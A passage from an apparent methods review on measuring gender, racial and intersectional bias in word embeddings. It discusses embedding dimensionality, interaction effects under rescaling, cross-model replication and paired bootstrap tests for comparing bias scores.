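| European American / African American names, pleasant / unpleasant | word2vec | 0.76 | 0.33 | −0.61 |
| | fastText | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Male / female names, career / family | word2vec | 1.85 | 0.04 | −0.84 |
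| | fastText | −0.49 | 0.30 | −0.50 |

The paper states that WEAT scores run from −1 to 1, but its reported mean of 1.85 is possible only on the usual scale from −2 to 2.

Career–family bias in word2vec correlates strongly with the number of dimensions, but the scores vary so little that the trend has no practical importance. The racial score varies much more, and its standard deviation of 0.33 is enough to move a result between a medium and a large effect. Rai and Awekar conclude that bias changes considerably with dimensionality but in no uniform direction, because both algorithms show some positive and some negative correlations.

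That conclusion is sound for the two algorithms together, but the word2vec correlations tend to be negative. Six of the eight are −0.56 or below, and the other two are 0.07 and 0.25. But the evidence for any single trend is weak. With seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and only two of the word2vec correlations do. The 1,000-dimensional model also influences the correlations far more than the others do because its size is so far from theirs, and hardly anyone uses vectors that large.

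The flowers–insects result suggests that the largest word2vec models are faulty. A straight line fitted to the seven scores, calculated from their mean, spread and correlation with the number of dimensions, would fall from about 1.4 at 100 dimensions to less than 0.2 at 1,000. English writers surely associate flowers with pleasant things more than they associate insects with them, so a model in which this association nearly disappears has probably learned the words badly. That would also be the cause of any fall in its social biases.

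The fastText scores are also doubtful. Women's names lean towards careers in these models, but Lauscher and Glavaš, who also used fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia, obtained a score of 1.83 in the opposite direction. A fault in the training or the calculation is more likely than a real reversal. The word2vec rows are better evidence, and they show that two tests on the same models can differ greatly in how much their results depend on the number of dimensions.

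### Why bias could peak at a moderate size

A correlation can miss a bias that rises with dimensionality and then falls. Bhatia (2017), in *The semantic representation of prejudice and stereotypes*, found this pattern with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each document. Singular value decomposition then finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in the table. The researcher decides how many of these patterns to keep, and that number is the model's dimensionality.

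Bhatia used two collections of American news from the 1990s, one of about 52 million words from the *Los Angeles Times* and *Washington Post* and one of about 173 million words from the *New York Times*. For each collection he built one model with 2 dimensions, 19 with 50 to 950 dimensions, and one that kept the full table, for a total of 42 models.

To compare the models fairly, he replaced cosines with ranks. For each name, he ranked all the attribute words by their similarity to it and added up the ranks of the words in one list. He then compared the average sums for the two groups of names. Unlike raw gaps, ranks do not change when all similarities shrink together.

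| Association tested | Models with the expected direction, of 42 | Strongest at, *LA Times* and *Washington Post* | Strongest at, *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American men's names with negative words | 35 | 200 dimensions | 150 dimensions |
| African American women's names with negative words | 41 | 150 dimensions | 250 dimensions |
| Women's names with weakness | 39 | 450 dimensions | 400 dimensions |
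| Women's names with family | 41 | 150 dimensions | 150 dimensions |

The comparison groups were White names in the first two rows and men's names in the others. The associations had the same direction in nearly all the models, but the biases weakened or disappeared with very few or very many dimensions. Many of the associations in the expected direction were not statistically significant. For African American men's names, only 18 of the 42 models produced a significant result.

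Bhatia attributes the peak to how LSA generalizes. Suppose a newspaper mentions some women's names near family words and others only in reports on sport or crime. The full table has a separate record for each name, so only the first set is associated with family. LSA reduces the table by describing many names with few patterns, which makes names that appear in partly similar contexts more alike. The association with family then spreads to the other women's names. With only two dimensions, men's and women's names also become alike, and the contrast is lost.

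He tested this by measuring how closely names in the same group cluster. Models that grouped the names well also tended to have stronger biases, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.57 in the four tests above. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a moderate number of dimensions could improve both the grouping and the attribute words' vectors. Also, in the *Los Angeles Times* and *Washington Post* models, names clustered most clearly by race at 350 dimensions, but the racial biases were strongest at 150 and 200.

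The result for Latino surnames was less stable. At 300 dimensions, the size that LSA researchers usually recommend, there was no significant difference between Latino and White surnames in either collection. At 50 dimensions, Latino surnames leaned towards negative words in both. In the *New York Times*, this association weakened and then reversed as the number of dimensions rose. One of the 21 models had a significant bias against Latino names and six had one against White names, so a researcher who used only one model could have found bias against either group or no significant bias.

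The best number of dimensions for LSA may not be the best for GloVe or word2vec, which use nearby words instead of whole articles and learn their vectors differently. Bhatia's peaks are therefore a reason to test several sizes rather than to prefer 150 or 200 dimensions.

### Bias in one direction and in many

Removing dimensions may affect a bias axis and WEAT differently, because the axis uses one direction and WEAT compares words across the whole space. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) examined this difference in GloVe, word2vec and fastText. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the differences between the vectors of gendered pairs, such as *he* and *she*, vary most. They then deleted these directions from all the word vectors, individually and in growing groups.

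The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation in the pair differences, and the first five for nearly 80%. In all three embeddings, removing the first component reduced Direct Bias almost to zero, while removing others made little difference. WEAT bias stayed fairly stable when any single component was removed, but removing several moved it up and down differently in each model.

The collapse of Direct Bias is less informative than it seems because, if the gender direction is the first component, deleting that component removes every word's projection onto it by definition. The 48% is better evidence of concentration, although the differences between paired words can't vary in more directions than there are pairs. The WEAT result does not follow from a definition, and it is a reason to expect the two kinds of measure to disagree when dimensionality changes. Kresin and colleagues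 did not test this, however, because they deleted gender directions from finished vectors instead of training smaller models.

Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) independently found evidence that bias is spread out. In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, they tested six sets of embeddings. After removing the bias direction with Hard Debiasing, a standard method, they could still train a classifier to predict a word's original lean from the remaining embeddings. Their WEAT results differ from the 2026 paper's because Hard Debiasing generally removed the stereotypes that WEAT had detected. This could be because the method also adjusts the gendered pairs so that neutral words are equally close to both members.

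### Testing a finding at several sizes

The applied study *Schizophrenia more employable than depression?* (Lange, Koliousis and colleagues, 2025) based its conclusion on one embedding size. The researchers placed psychiatric diagnoses on an axis from *unemployable* to *employable* in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. They used only the 300-dimensional version because more dimensions can encode more information. Depression scored −0.079 and schizophrenia −0.056, and they concluded that GloVe embeddings associate depression with lower employability.

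The difference is 0.023, less than half the standard deviation of a random cosine at that size. The results also changed when Lange and colleagues checked them with other words. Psychosis was among the more employable conditions on the original axis but the least reliable diagnosis on an axis from *unreliable* to *reliable*. They could have repeated the test at 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, since Stanford also publishes its Wikipedia and newswire vectors at those sizes. If depression and schizophrenia had changed places, the answer to the question in the paper's title would have depended on the number of dimensions.

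For a finding from GloVe, a reasonable test uses 100, 200 and 300 dimensions, with 50 as a stress test. The 2024 Wiki-Giga vectors with 200 and 300 dimensions provide the cleanest ready-made comparison. At each size, the researcher should calculate:

- the gap, the spread within the lists and the effect size
- the average absolute cosine of about 1,000 random word pairs, drawn from words roughly as frequent as the test words
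- the flowers–insects effect, as a check on the quality of the model
- the rank correlation of the individual words' scores with those at the other sizes

The Common Crawl GloVe files have only one size, so it is tempting to keep the first 100 numbers of each 300-dimensional vector. In LSA this would be legitimate, because the dimensions run from the strongest pattern to the weakest and a smaller model is simply the first part of a larger one. GloVe and word2vec dimensions have no such order. Their training goals depend on products between vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves those products unchanged while altering every number. The first 100 numbers are thus close to an arbitrary sample, and for two unrelated words, keeping only these shifts the cosine by a random amount of typically

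√(1/100 − 1/300) ≈ 0.08

which is larger than many of the gaps that researchers report. Principal component analysis of the whole vocabulary reduces the damage by putting the strongest directions first. Even so, the result is a compressed 300-dimensional model. A model trained with 100 dimensions has to fit the text with fewer numbers from the start, and it can arrive at different similarities. Anyone who wants to know whether the choice of size affected a finding needs models trained at each size, with the same text, context window, minimum word count and number of passes.

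If the raw gap shrinks in proportion to the cosines between random pairs, it is not a concern as long as the effect size and the order of the words stay stable. An association that weakens only at 50 dimensions or fewer is not a concern either, because the model may have too few dimensions to separate the groups. If the flowers–insects effect collapses at the same number of dimensions as the social bias, the likely cause is a poor model.

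A finding is doubtful if its sign changes between 100 and 300 dimensions while the flowers–insects effect remains strong, or if it is clear at one size but absent at the neighbouring sizes. So is a claim that one corpus is more biased than another if their order depends on the number of dimensions. In such cases the researcher should report the result at every size, since the 300-dimensional result is not necessarily correct just because it comes from the largest file available.

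## Testing whether a moderation effect holds in another model

Two models can rank every group in the same order and still show different moderation effects. In the invented example below, a researcher measures how similar first names are to words for people in general, such as *person* and *human*, and tests whether the gap between men's and women's names is the same for White and Asian names. Model B's similarities are the squares of model A's, and model C's are the square roots of model A's.

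| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men's names | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.707 |
| White women's names | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.632 |
| Asian men's names | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.548 |
| Asian women's names | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.447 |
| Gender gap, White names | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.075 |
| Gender gap, Asian names | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.101 |
| Moderation effect | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.026 |

All three models rank the four groups in the same order, and men's names are always closer than women's names to the person words. But the researcher would find no moderation in model A, a stronger male bias among White names in model B, and a stronger male bias among Asian names in model C.

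Only a curved relationship between two models' similarities can create or reverse a moderation effect; doubling every similarity or adding the same amount to each can't. Curvature is easy to introduce, since the cosine is a curved function of the angle between two vectors. Model A's cosine gap is 0.10 for both White and Asian names, but measured as an angle it is 6.4 degrees for White names and 5.9 degrees for Asian names.

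Moderation effects are also noisier than main effects. The main effect here is the gender gap averaged over White and Asian names, and the moderation effect is the difference between the White and Asian gaps. If each of the four group averages has an independent standard error of *e*, the main effect has a standard error of *e* and the moderation effect has a standard error of 2*e*. The moderation effect is also usually smaller. When both gaps have the same sign, it exceeds the main effect only if one gap is more than three times the other.

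With gaps of 0.04 and 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01 for each group, the averaged gap is three times its standard error, while the moderation effect is only as large as its standard error. The researcher would need about nine times as many names to establish the moderation effect as firmly as the averaged gap.

### Which interactions survive a change of scale

Psychologists faced the scale problem long before word embeddings existed. In a memory experiment, they can observe how often people answer correctly, but they want to know how much information people have kept. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) made up a hypothetical example in which correct answers decline faster over time in one condition than in another. He drew four curves that could link the quality of the stored information to the chance of a correct answer. Forgetting was faster in that condition with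 two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions with the third, and slower in that condition with the fourth.

Loftus concluded that researchers who know only that the curve always rises can interpret a crossover interaction but no other kind. In a crossover, the order of two groups depends on the other factor. For example, men's names might be closer than women's names to the person words among White names, but farther from them among Asian names. A rescaling that preserves order would keep these gaps opposite in sign. It would also keep a gap of exactly zero at zero, so an interaction survives if only one group has a gap. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues call crossovers nonremovable and all other interactions removable.

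The absence of an interaction also depends on the scale when both factors have main effects, as gender and race do in model A.

A short calculation identifies the type of interaction. For the averages of White men's (*a*), White women's (*b*), Asian men's (*c*) and Asian women's names (*d*), the three effects are:

gender = (a + c) − (b + d)

race = (a + b) − (c + d)

interaction = (a + d) − (b + c)

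In model B these three effects are 0.14, 0.28 and 0.04. If the interaction is smaller than both main effects, ignoring signs, the four averages contain no crossover and some rescaling can remove the interaction. If the interaction is larger than one of the main effects, it is a crossover, and that main effect is doubtful instead. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives the general rule that the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable. This corrects Loftus, who treated main effects as always interpretable.

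Embeddings add a complication because a bias score averages many cosines, and a change of scale can reverse the order of two averages even when it preserves the order of the individual cosines. Suppose one group's cosines are 0.10 and 0.50 and another's are both 0.32. The averages are 0.30 and 0.32, but if the cosines are squared first, the averages are 0.13 and 0.10. A small crossover between averages can therefore appear or vanish with a change of scale. Comparing medians as well as means gives some protection, because with an odd number of words, the same word remains the median as long as the order is preserved.

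### "People = men" in fastText and GloVe

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested an interaction in one model, then repeated the test in another. They started from the idea that English treats men as the default human. Using the fastText vectors from the Common Crawl of May 2017, they compared 30 words for people with 36 words for men and 38 words for women. They did the same for two lists of personality traits and a list of verbs that describe what people do.

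They also predicted an asymmetry. If the concept of a person overlaps with that of a man, words for men should be about equally close to every human trait, whether stereotypically male or female, while words for women should be closer to stereotypically female traits. This would be an interaction between the gender of the words and the stereotype attached to the traits. No order-preserving rescaling could remove it, because the predicted difference for men's words is zero.

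*Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN* reports replications that used the same word lists with GloVe vectors, also from Common Crawl. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analyses before extracting the new vectors. The paper describes the replications as a test of the algorithm, but the GloVe files are older than the 2017 crawl, so the text changed too. The table combines results from the article and its supplement. Each number is a difference measured in standard deviations of the similarity scores, and all of them are significant.

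| Effect | fastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| People words closer to men's than women's words (Study 1) | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 538 traits closer to men's words (Study 2A) | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 178 traits closer to men's words (Study 2B) | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 252 verb entries closer to men's words (Study 3) | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Interaction with stereotype, 145 of the 538 traits (Study 2A) | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Interaction with stereotype, 178 traits (Study 2B) | 0.35 | 0.38 |
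| Interaction with stereotype, verbs (Study 3) | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The interactions replicate at least as well as the main effects. Each interaction differs by 0.03 between the models, while the main effects differ by up to 0.20. Similar interactions can have different causes, so the next table shows how much closer each set of gender words is to stereotypically female traits or verbs than to stereotypically male ones. Each interaction is the women's figure minus the men's, apart from rounding.

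| Words tested | Men's words, fastText | Men's words, GloVe | Women's words, fastText | Women's words, GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 traits | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 178 traits | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Verbs | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

All the figures for women's words are significant, but the only significant figure for men's words is the 0.35 for verbs in GloVe. The first row matches the prediction in both models. In the last row, men's words in GloVe are also associated with verbs such as *giggle* and *weep*, contrary to the prediction.

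Bailey and colleagues report this departure but consider the overall pattern consistent, since the lean is weaker for men's words than for women's. That is fair if the claim is only that women's words are more stereotyped. But because of the departure, rescaling the similarities might remove the interaction even if it preserved their order, which would otherwise be impossible. In GloVe, men's words have an average similarity of 0.17 to female verbs and 0.15 to male verbs, while the averages for women's words are 0.15 and 0.12. A scale that stretched the higher similarities would widen the men's difference relative to the women's and could remove the interaction.

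The fastText result for verbs is also inconclusive, because a nonsignificant difference of 0.20 (p = 0.13) is compatible both with no difference and with one as large as GloVe's. The claim that words for men carry no stereotype is therefore well supported for the 145 traits but much less so for verbs.

Bailey and colleagues tested the interactions in only some of their robustness checks. When they removed words such as *he* and *man*, which writers also use for people in general, the interactions stayed significant in both models, at 0.27 to 0.39. They also replicated their results in vectors from biomedical text. But when they left out one word at a time, or shuffled the gender words at random, they examined only the main effects. A single influential verb could therefore affect the interaction more than these checks would reveal.

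They also suggested using first names to test whether the bias is stronger for some groups than for others. In a 2024 follow-up with about 4,000 names, the bias was weaker for Asian names, and the follow-up's first study replicated fully in GloVe. This result has the same form as model B in the invented example. If Asian names are less similar to the person words overall, a curved scale alone could produce a smaller gap among them, so readers need all four averages to judge the result.

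### A WEAT score is already an interaction

A WEAT score cannot show the asymmetry that Bailey and colleagues found. WEAT contrasts two target lists and two attribute lists, so its score is a difference of differences. The same score can arise because men's and women's words lean in opposite directions or because only women's words lean in one.

Bailey and colleagues ran WEAT on their data and found stereotyping in every study, with effect sizes of 0.57 to 0.67 in fastText and 0.73 to 0.89 in GloVe. For the verbs, the WEAT effect size was higher in GloVe (0.73) than in fastText (0.64), but the interaction in the earlier table was lower (0.31 versus 0.34). The two measures rank the models differently because they divide by different standard deviations.

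A study that compares WEAT scores for White and Asian names is estimating a three-way interaction, and testing whether the comparison holds in a second model adds a fourth factor. Each added factor makes the estimate noisier. It is often better to start with one attribute list, such as the person words, and add a contrasting list only if the claim requires it.

### Do national wealth and individualism moderate stereotypes?

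In other studies, the moderator is a property of the people who wrote the text. Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, measured stereotypes in single-language fastText models, 82 trained on Wikipedia and 75 on Common Crawl. Napp translated the English word lists, calculated the raw gap for three stereotypes, and assigned each language to the country that contributes most to its Wikipedia.

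In the English Common Crawl model, which stands for the United States, *salary* and *career*, for example, lean clearly towards male words, and *wedding* and *children* towards female ones, with a gap of 0.042. In the Bengali model, which stands for Bangladesh, the same words are roughly balanced, with a gap of −0.003.

This table gives, for each source, the correlation of each stereotype with a standard index of national individualism and with national income. The last column shows how well the two sources agree about the stereotype itself.

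| Stereotype | Individualism, Wikipedia | Individualism, Common Crawl | Income, Wikipedia | Income, Common Crawl | Agreement between sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career / family | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics / liberal arts | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Science / arts | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| All three combined | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

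In both sources, stereotypes are stronger in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries, and every correlation with these two moderators is significant. When Napp put both moderators into one regression, only individualism remained significant.

The sources agree much less about individual languages than about the general trend, because errors that affect one language in one source partly cancel out over some sixty countries. A researcher could therefore trust the trend while doubting that, for example, Turkish is more stereotyped than Croatian.

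As with Bailey's verbs, the overall difference is more stable than its parts. Napp used single-category scores to find which words were responsible for the trend. In both the Wikipedia and Common Crawl models, female words lean further towards family in more individualistic countries, while male words show no significant change. In the Wikipedia models, family words also lean further towards female words and away from male words in those countries, but this does not replicate in the Common Crawl models.

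The two sets of results are also less independent than their labels suggest. The Common Crawl vectors that Napp used come from fastText's release for 157 languages and were trained on both Common Crawl and Wikipedia, so Wikipedia text contributed to both sets of results. Both sets also rely on the same translations. Napp repeated the analysis with other word lists, another translation tool and controls for language family and grammatical gender, and the trend held.

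Raw gaps are sensitive to differences in scale between the models, but Napp got the same results with WEAT effect sizes, which correct for differences in overall spread but not for curvature.

The amount of text is harder to rule out as an explanation. Richer countries tend to have more text online, and Napp acknowledges that data volume may be related to economic development. The Arabic comparison by Lauscher's group showed that more text can make a stereotype detectable. Adding corpus size to the regression as a competing moderator would test whether wealth or individualism predicts anything that corpus size does not.

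### Crossing gender, race and class

*Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues, 2024) makes a wider comparison of models. Its method, Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction (FISE), places 100 traits on two bias axes. If *kind* is closer to *White* words than to *Black* words and closer to women's words than to men's, it counts as a trait of White women. The result is the percentage of traits in each of the four combinations.

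They applied the method to three static files and to the contextual model BERT, from which they extracted vectors in three ways. Two of these put the group words into short sentences such as "This is a rich Black woman", and the third used the group words alone. The percentages for race and gender are:

| Model and method | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
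| GloVe 840B | 59 | 6 | 30 | 5 |
| GloVe 6B | 46 | 10 | 21 | 23 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 40 | 15 | 24 | 21 |
| BERT, sentences, first part of each group word | 26 | 7 | 61 | 6 |
| BERT, sentences, whole group words | 35 | 2 | 56 | 7 |
| BERT, group words alone | 27 | 9 | 45 | 19 |

Charlesworth and colleagues summarized the differences between the six rows with Cramér's V, which is 0 when every method distributes the traits identically and 1 when the distributions differ as much as possible. It was 0.24 for race and gender, 0.19 for gender and class, and 0.18 for race and class. They describe these values as small and the patterns as generally similar.

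The table shows that results can differ in important ways even when V is small. White men have the most traits in all three static files, and White women have the most with all three BERT methods, so a study of which group dominates English would reach opposite conclusions about gender depending on the type of model. V also compares only the totals, so two methods could produce the same percentages while assigning different traits to each group.

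Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that static vectors reflect the dominance of default groups, while BERT, which processes the group words together, highlights less expected combinations such as rich women. They may be right, but the comparison includes only one contextual model. Its inputs also combine the groups in a way that the static analysis does not, so the difference could come from the inputs as much as from the model.

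The division between static and contextual models is also less consistent for gender and class. Rich men have the most traits in both GloVe files, but poor men do in fastText (32%). With BERT, rich women have the most in the two sentence methods. When the group words stand alone, poor women have the most, with 34% against 30% for rich women, although the published table highlights the 30%. Only the combination of race and class has the same top group, White and rich, in all six cases.

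### A large group of traits is not a moderation effect

It is tempting to read the 59% for White men in GloVe 840B as an effect of being both White and male. But in that file, 65% of the traits fall on the male side and 89% on the White side. If the two positions were unrelated, the share for White men would be

0.65 × 0.89 = 58%

which is almost exactly the observed share. The dominance of White men in this file therefore comes from two separate main effects. In GloVe 6B, the same calculation predicts 38% and the observed share is 46%, so traits that lean male also tend to lean White. In the fastText file the figures are 35% and 40%. The static files agree about the largest group but not about how strongly gender and race are connected.

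These percentages also depend on where zero falls on each axis, because a general shift towards the White or male side moves many traits across zero at once. Charlesworth and colleagues partly address this by standardizing the similarities before comparing the kinds of traits each group receives, so that the four combinations contain roughly equal numbers of traits. The researchers also acknowledge that crossing two separately built axes may not suit theories that treat an intersection as more than the sum of its parts.

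The standardized results for GloVe 840B contain a crossover. Among traits on the White side, 56% of the men's and 50% of the women's are positive. On the Black side the order reverses, with 43% for men and 48% for women. Because of this reversal, no order-preserving rescaling of the four percentages could remove the interaction. But each combination of race and gender has only about 25 traits, so a single trait changes a percentage by four points. The crossover therefore depends on two or three traits and could be due to chance.

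### Testing the difference directly

None of these comparisons fully establishes whether a moderation effect differs between two models. Bailey and colleagues analysed each model separately and found a significant interaction in both, which shows that both contain one, but not that the two are equally large. Researchers more often make the opposite mistake of concluding that an interaction failed to replicate because it is significant in one model and not in the other. Suppose the moderation effect is 0.030 in one model and 0.018 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.012. Only the first is significant, but the difference of 0.012 is smaller than its own standard error, which is 0.017 if the two estimates are independent.

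The direct test puts the data from both models into a single analysis. Its key quantity is

three-way effect = moderation effect in model B − moderation effect in model A

For the example with first names, the researcher makes one row for each name in each model, containing the name's average similarity to the person words. She then fits a regression of the form

similarity = gender × race × model + a baseline for each name

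The multiplication signs mean the regression includes each factor and all their combinations. The term that combines all three estimates the three-way effect. The regression needs separate baselines because the same names appear in both models, so the two rows for *Emily* are not independent.

With two models and one score per name in each, the researcher can get the same estimate more simply by subtracting each name's score in model A from its score in model B and testing for a gender-by-race interaction in the differences. With three or more models, the full regression is more convenient.

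A small change to Bailey and colleagues' analysis would test whether the interaction for verbs differs between fastText (0.34) and GloVe (0.31). They had already fitted three-way regressions in fastText to test whether this interaction depended on a verb's emotional tone or on whether the person was its subject or object. The new regression would replace tone with the choice of model and add the GloVe scores.

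Their results also show how imprecise a three-way term can be. One of the terms for emotional tone was −0.24 and not significant (p = 0.10), although the main effect on the same verbs was about as large, at 0.26, and highly significant. A comparison between embeddings has an advantage here, because every word appears in both models. If each group average has a standard error of *e* and the words' scores correlate at *r* between the models, then

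standard error of the three-way effect = 2e × √(2 × (1 − r))

At a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, the standard error of the difference between their moderation effects equals the standard error of the effect within one model. At 0.8, it is about a third smaller. Comparing two models that rank the names similarly is therefore fairly precise, even if each model's own estimate of the moderation effect is not.

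The researcher should run the test on more than one scale. Raw cosines are the easiest to interpret but are sensitive to how widely each model spreads its vectors. Subtracting each model's mean similarity and dividing by its standard deviation corrects for this. Replacing all the similarities in a model with their ranks goes further and removes every order-preserving difference between the models. For models A and B from the invented example, the three versions give:

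| Scale | Moderation effect, model A | Moderation effect, model B | Three-way effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosines | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Standardized within each model | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Ranks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking correctly shows that the two models contain the same information about the four groups. Standardizing does not, because the relationship between the models is curved. In real data, the researcher should rank the individual cosines before averaging them, since a curved scale can change the order of the averages. Ranks are no more the true scale of association than cosines are, but they are useful because they must give identical results for two models that differ only in scale.

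A three-way effect that appears in raw cosines but not in ranks suggests that the models differ mainly in scale. If the effect doesn't appear on any scale, the confidence interval matters more than the p-value. An interval from −0.005 to 0.005 is good evidence that a moderation effect of 0.03 holds in the second model, while an interval from −0.04 to 0.04 is too wide to tell. The researcher should decide before the test how large a difference would change her conclusion.

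If the effect remains after the scores are converted to ranks, the models probably differ in what they associate with the groups, and comparing the four averages across models shows where they differ. If, for example, three averages barely change and only the average for Asian women's names rises, the moderation effect depends on that one list of names. The next step is then to check how often those names occur in each model's training text and whether any are also ordinary words.

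## Telling a difference between models from noise

Two models almost never give identical bias scores, even when they don't differ in any way that matters. Training the same algorithm twice on the same text, starting from different random numbers, produces slightly different vectors and a slightly different gap between men's and women's names. Before looking for why two models disagree, a researcher needs to know whether their difference is larger than chance would produce.

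### Three sources of uncertainty

| Source | Why the score could have been different | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the lists | Another researcher might choose other names or traits | Resample the words |
| Random start | Training begins with random numbers in every vector | Train many models with different random seeds |
| Finite text | The same people might have written other sentences | Resample the documents and retrain, or use the word counts |

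Someone who downloads pretrained embeddings has a vector for every word, so she can measure how a bias score changes with the word lists. She can't measure how it would change if the embeddings were retrained, because she can't rerun the training and usually has neither the corpus nor the co-occurrence counts. The score is the same every time she calculates it, which can make the file seem free of random variation. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) borrow the phrase "fixed randomness" for this, because the publisher drew the random numbers once and every user's results depend on that draw.

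An interval that reflects only the choice of words is too narrow for a claim about two algorithms or two communities, because the results also vary with the random start of training and the finite sample of text. Neither matters for a claim about the two files themselves, because the files will never change.

### Significant in one model, not in the other

Suppose a bias score is 0.60 in model A and 0.40 in model B, each with a standard error of 0.25. Dividing each score by its standard error gives z = 2.4 for A and z = 1.6 for B. A score is significant at the 5% level if z exceeds 1.96, so the bias is significant in A and not in B. As with moderation effects, this doesn't show that the models differ, because neither test compared them. The comparison needs the standard error of the difference, which is

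√(0.25² + 0.25² − 2 × r × 0.25 × 0.25)

where *r* is the correlation between the errors of the two scores. If the errors are independent, the standard error is 0.35, and the difference of 0.20 has a z of about 0.6. If they correlate at 0.7, the standard error falls to 0.19 and z rises to about 1.0. The correlation would have to exceed 0.9 for this difference to be significant.

The errors in two models' bias scores usually correlate because both scores use the same words. If a list of women's names happens to include several with unusually pleasant associations, those names raise the score in both models. Subtracting one score from the other then cancels much of the error.

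Two scores can also differ significantly from each other when neither is significant on its own. Scores of 0.40 and −0.40 with the same standard errors are both nonsignificant, but they differ by 0.80, which gives a z of about 2.3 even if the errors are independent.

In Lauscher and Glavaš's Wikipedia results, the science–arts effect was 1.30 with fastText and a nonsignificant 0.39 with CBOW. With eight words per list, the standard error of a small WEAT effect is roughly 0.5. If both scores have that standard error, the difference of 0.91 has a z of 1.3 when their errors are independent and 2.3 when they correlate at 0.7. The published effect sizes therefore aren't enough to tell whether the algorithms differ on this test, but the scores of the individual words could be.

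### A paired bootstrap over words

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data at hand. To compare two models, the researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Keep only the words that both models contain. In each model, calculate the cosine of every target word with every attribute word.
2. Calculate the bias score in each model and subtract one from the other. This is the estimated difference.
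3. From each target list, draw at random as many words as the list contains, putting each word back after drawing it. Some words will come up twice and others not at all. Do the same with each attribute list.
4. Recalculate both models' scores using the same drawn words, and subtract again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 2,000 times and sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

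If the interval excludes zero, the choice of words is unlikely to explain the difference. Step 4 makes the bootstrap paired. Drawing separate words for each model would treat the two models' errors as independent, which would usually make the interval too wide.

Step 3 draws target and attribute words separately because each cosine compares one target word with one attribute word. If *Emily* is drawn twice and *wedding* three times, their cosine counts six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains this counting using experiments in which participants respond to words. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) shows that this method gives reasonable estimates of variance even for very uneven data. No bootstrap is exact for data of this kind, but according to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), drawing rows and columns separately overstates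 the variance only slightly. Short word lists cause the opposite error. With eight words, a bootstrap understates the standard error of a simple average by about 6%.

Drawing individual cosines instead would be a serious mistake, as an audit of models for matching people with jobs shows. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) used models that turn a whole text into one vector to measure how similar men's and women's biographies were within each of 28 professions. The first analysis treated every pair of biographies as a separate observation, up to about 290 million pairs in one profession, and gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference of 0.0046 between two models. But each biography appeared in thousands of pairs, so the data contained far less independent information than the test assumed.

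The corrected analysis gave each model one score per profession and resampled the 28 paired differences 2,000 times. Further training to separate relevant from irrelevant documents changed the similarity by −0.012, with an interval from −0.028 to 0.002. Knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce another model's output (here the original base model's), changed it by −0.177, with an interval from −0.187 to −0.167.

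Even in the second result, the difference between the models became unstable, and in some cases reversed, when Yadav subtracted the average vector or removed the directions of greatest variation. The narrow interval accounted only for the choice of professions, not for a difference in how the two models space their vectors, so the bootstrap is worth running on standardized scores or ranks as well as on raw cosines.

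Studies of language change also use bootstraps over words. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) uses one to put 95% intervals around the gender associations of words for home, work and politics in each year, because a single word can strongly affect the result for a short list. Separate intervals show how precise each year's score is. To test whether two years differ, a researcher would again have to use the same drawn words in both years and compute an interval for the difference.

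### How much the random start matters

Du and colleagues measured the effect of the random start directly. They trained skip-gram and GloVe on three corpora (the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians, and a set of Wikipedia articles), with 32 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 192 models. They then scored words against 23 gender pairs such as *father* and *mother*, using three scoring rules:

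- the difference between the word's cosines with the male and the female word
- RIPA, which projects the word onto the line between the gender pair without dividing out the word's own vector length
- a neighbourhood score, which takes the word's 100 nearest neighbours and subtracts the share that lean female from the share that lean male

Their measure of agreement, the intraclass correlation, is 1 if every seed gives the same scores and near 0 if the scores from different seeds are unrelated. For most words it was above 0.6, which indicates at least moderate reliability. Very unreliable words were rare. In the skip-gram models trained on Wikipedia, the correlation was below 0.5 for 0.01% of 10,000 common English words and for 0.1% of the full vocabulary.

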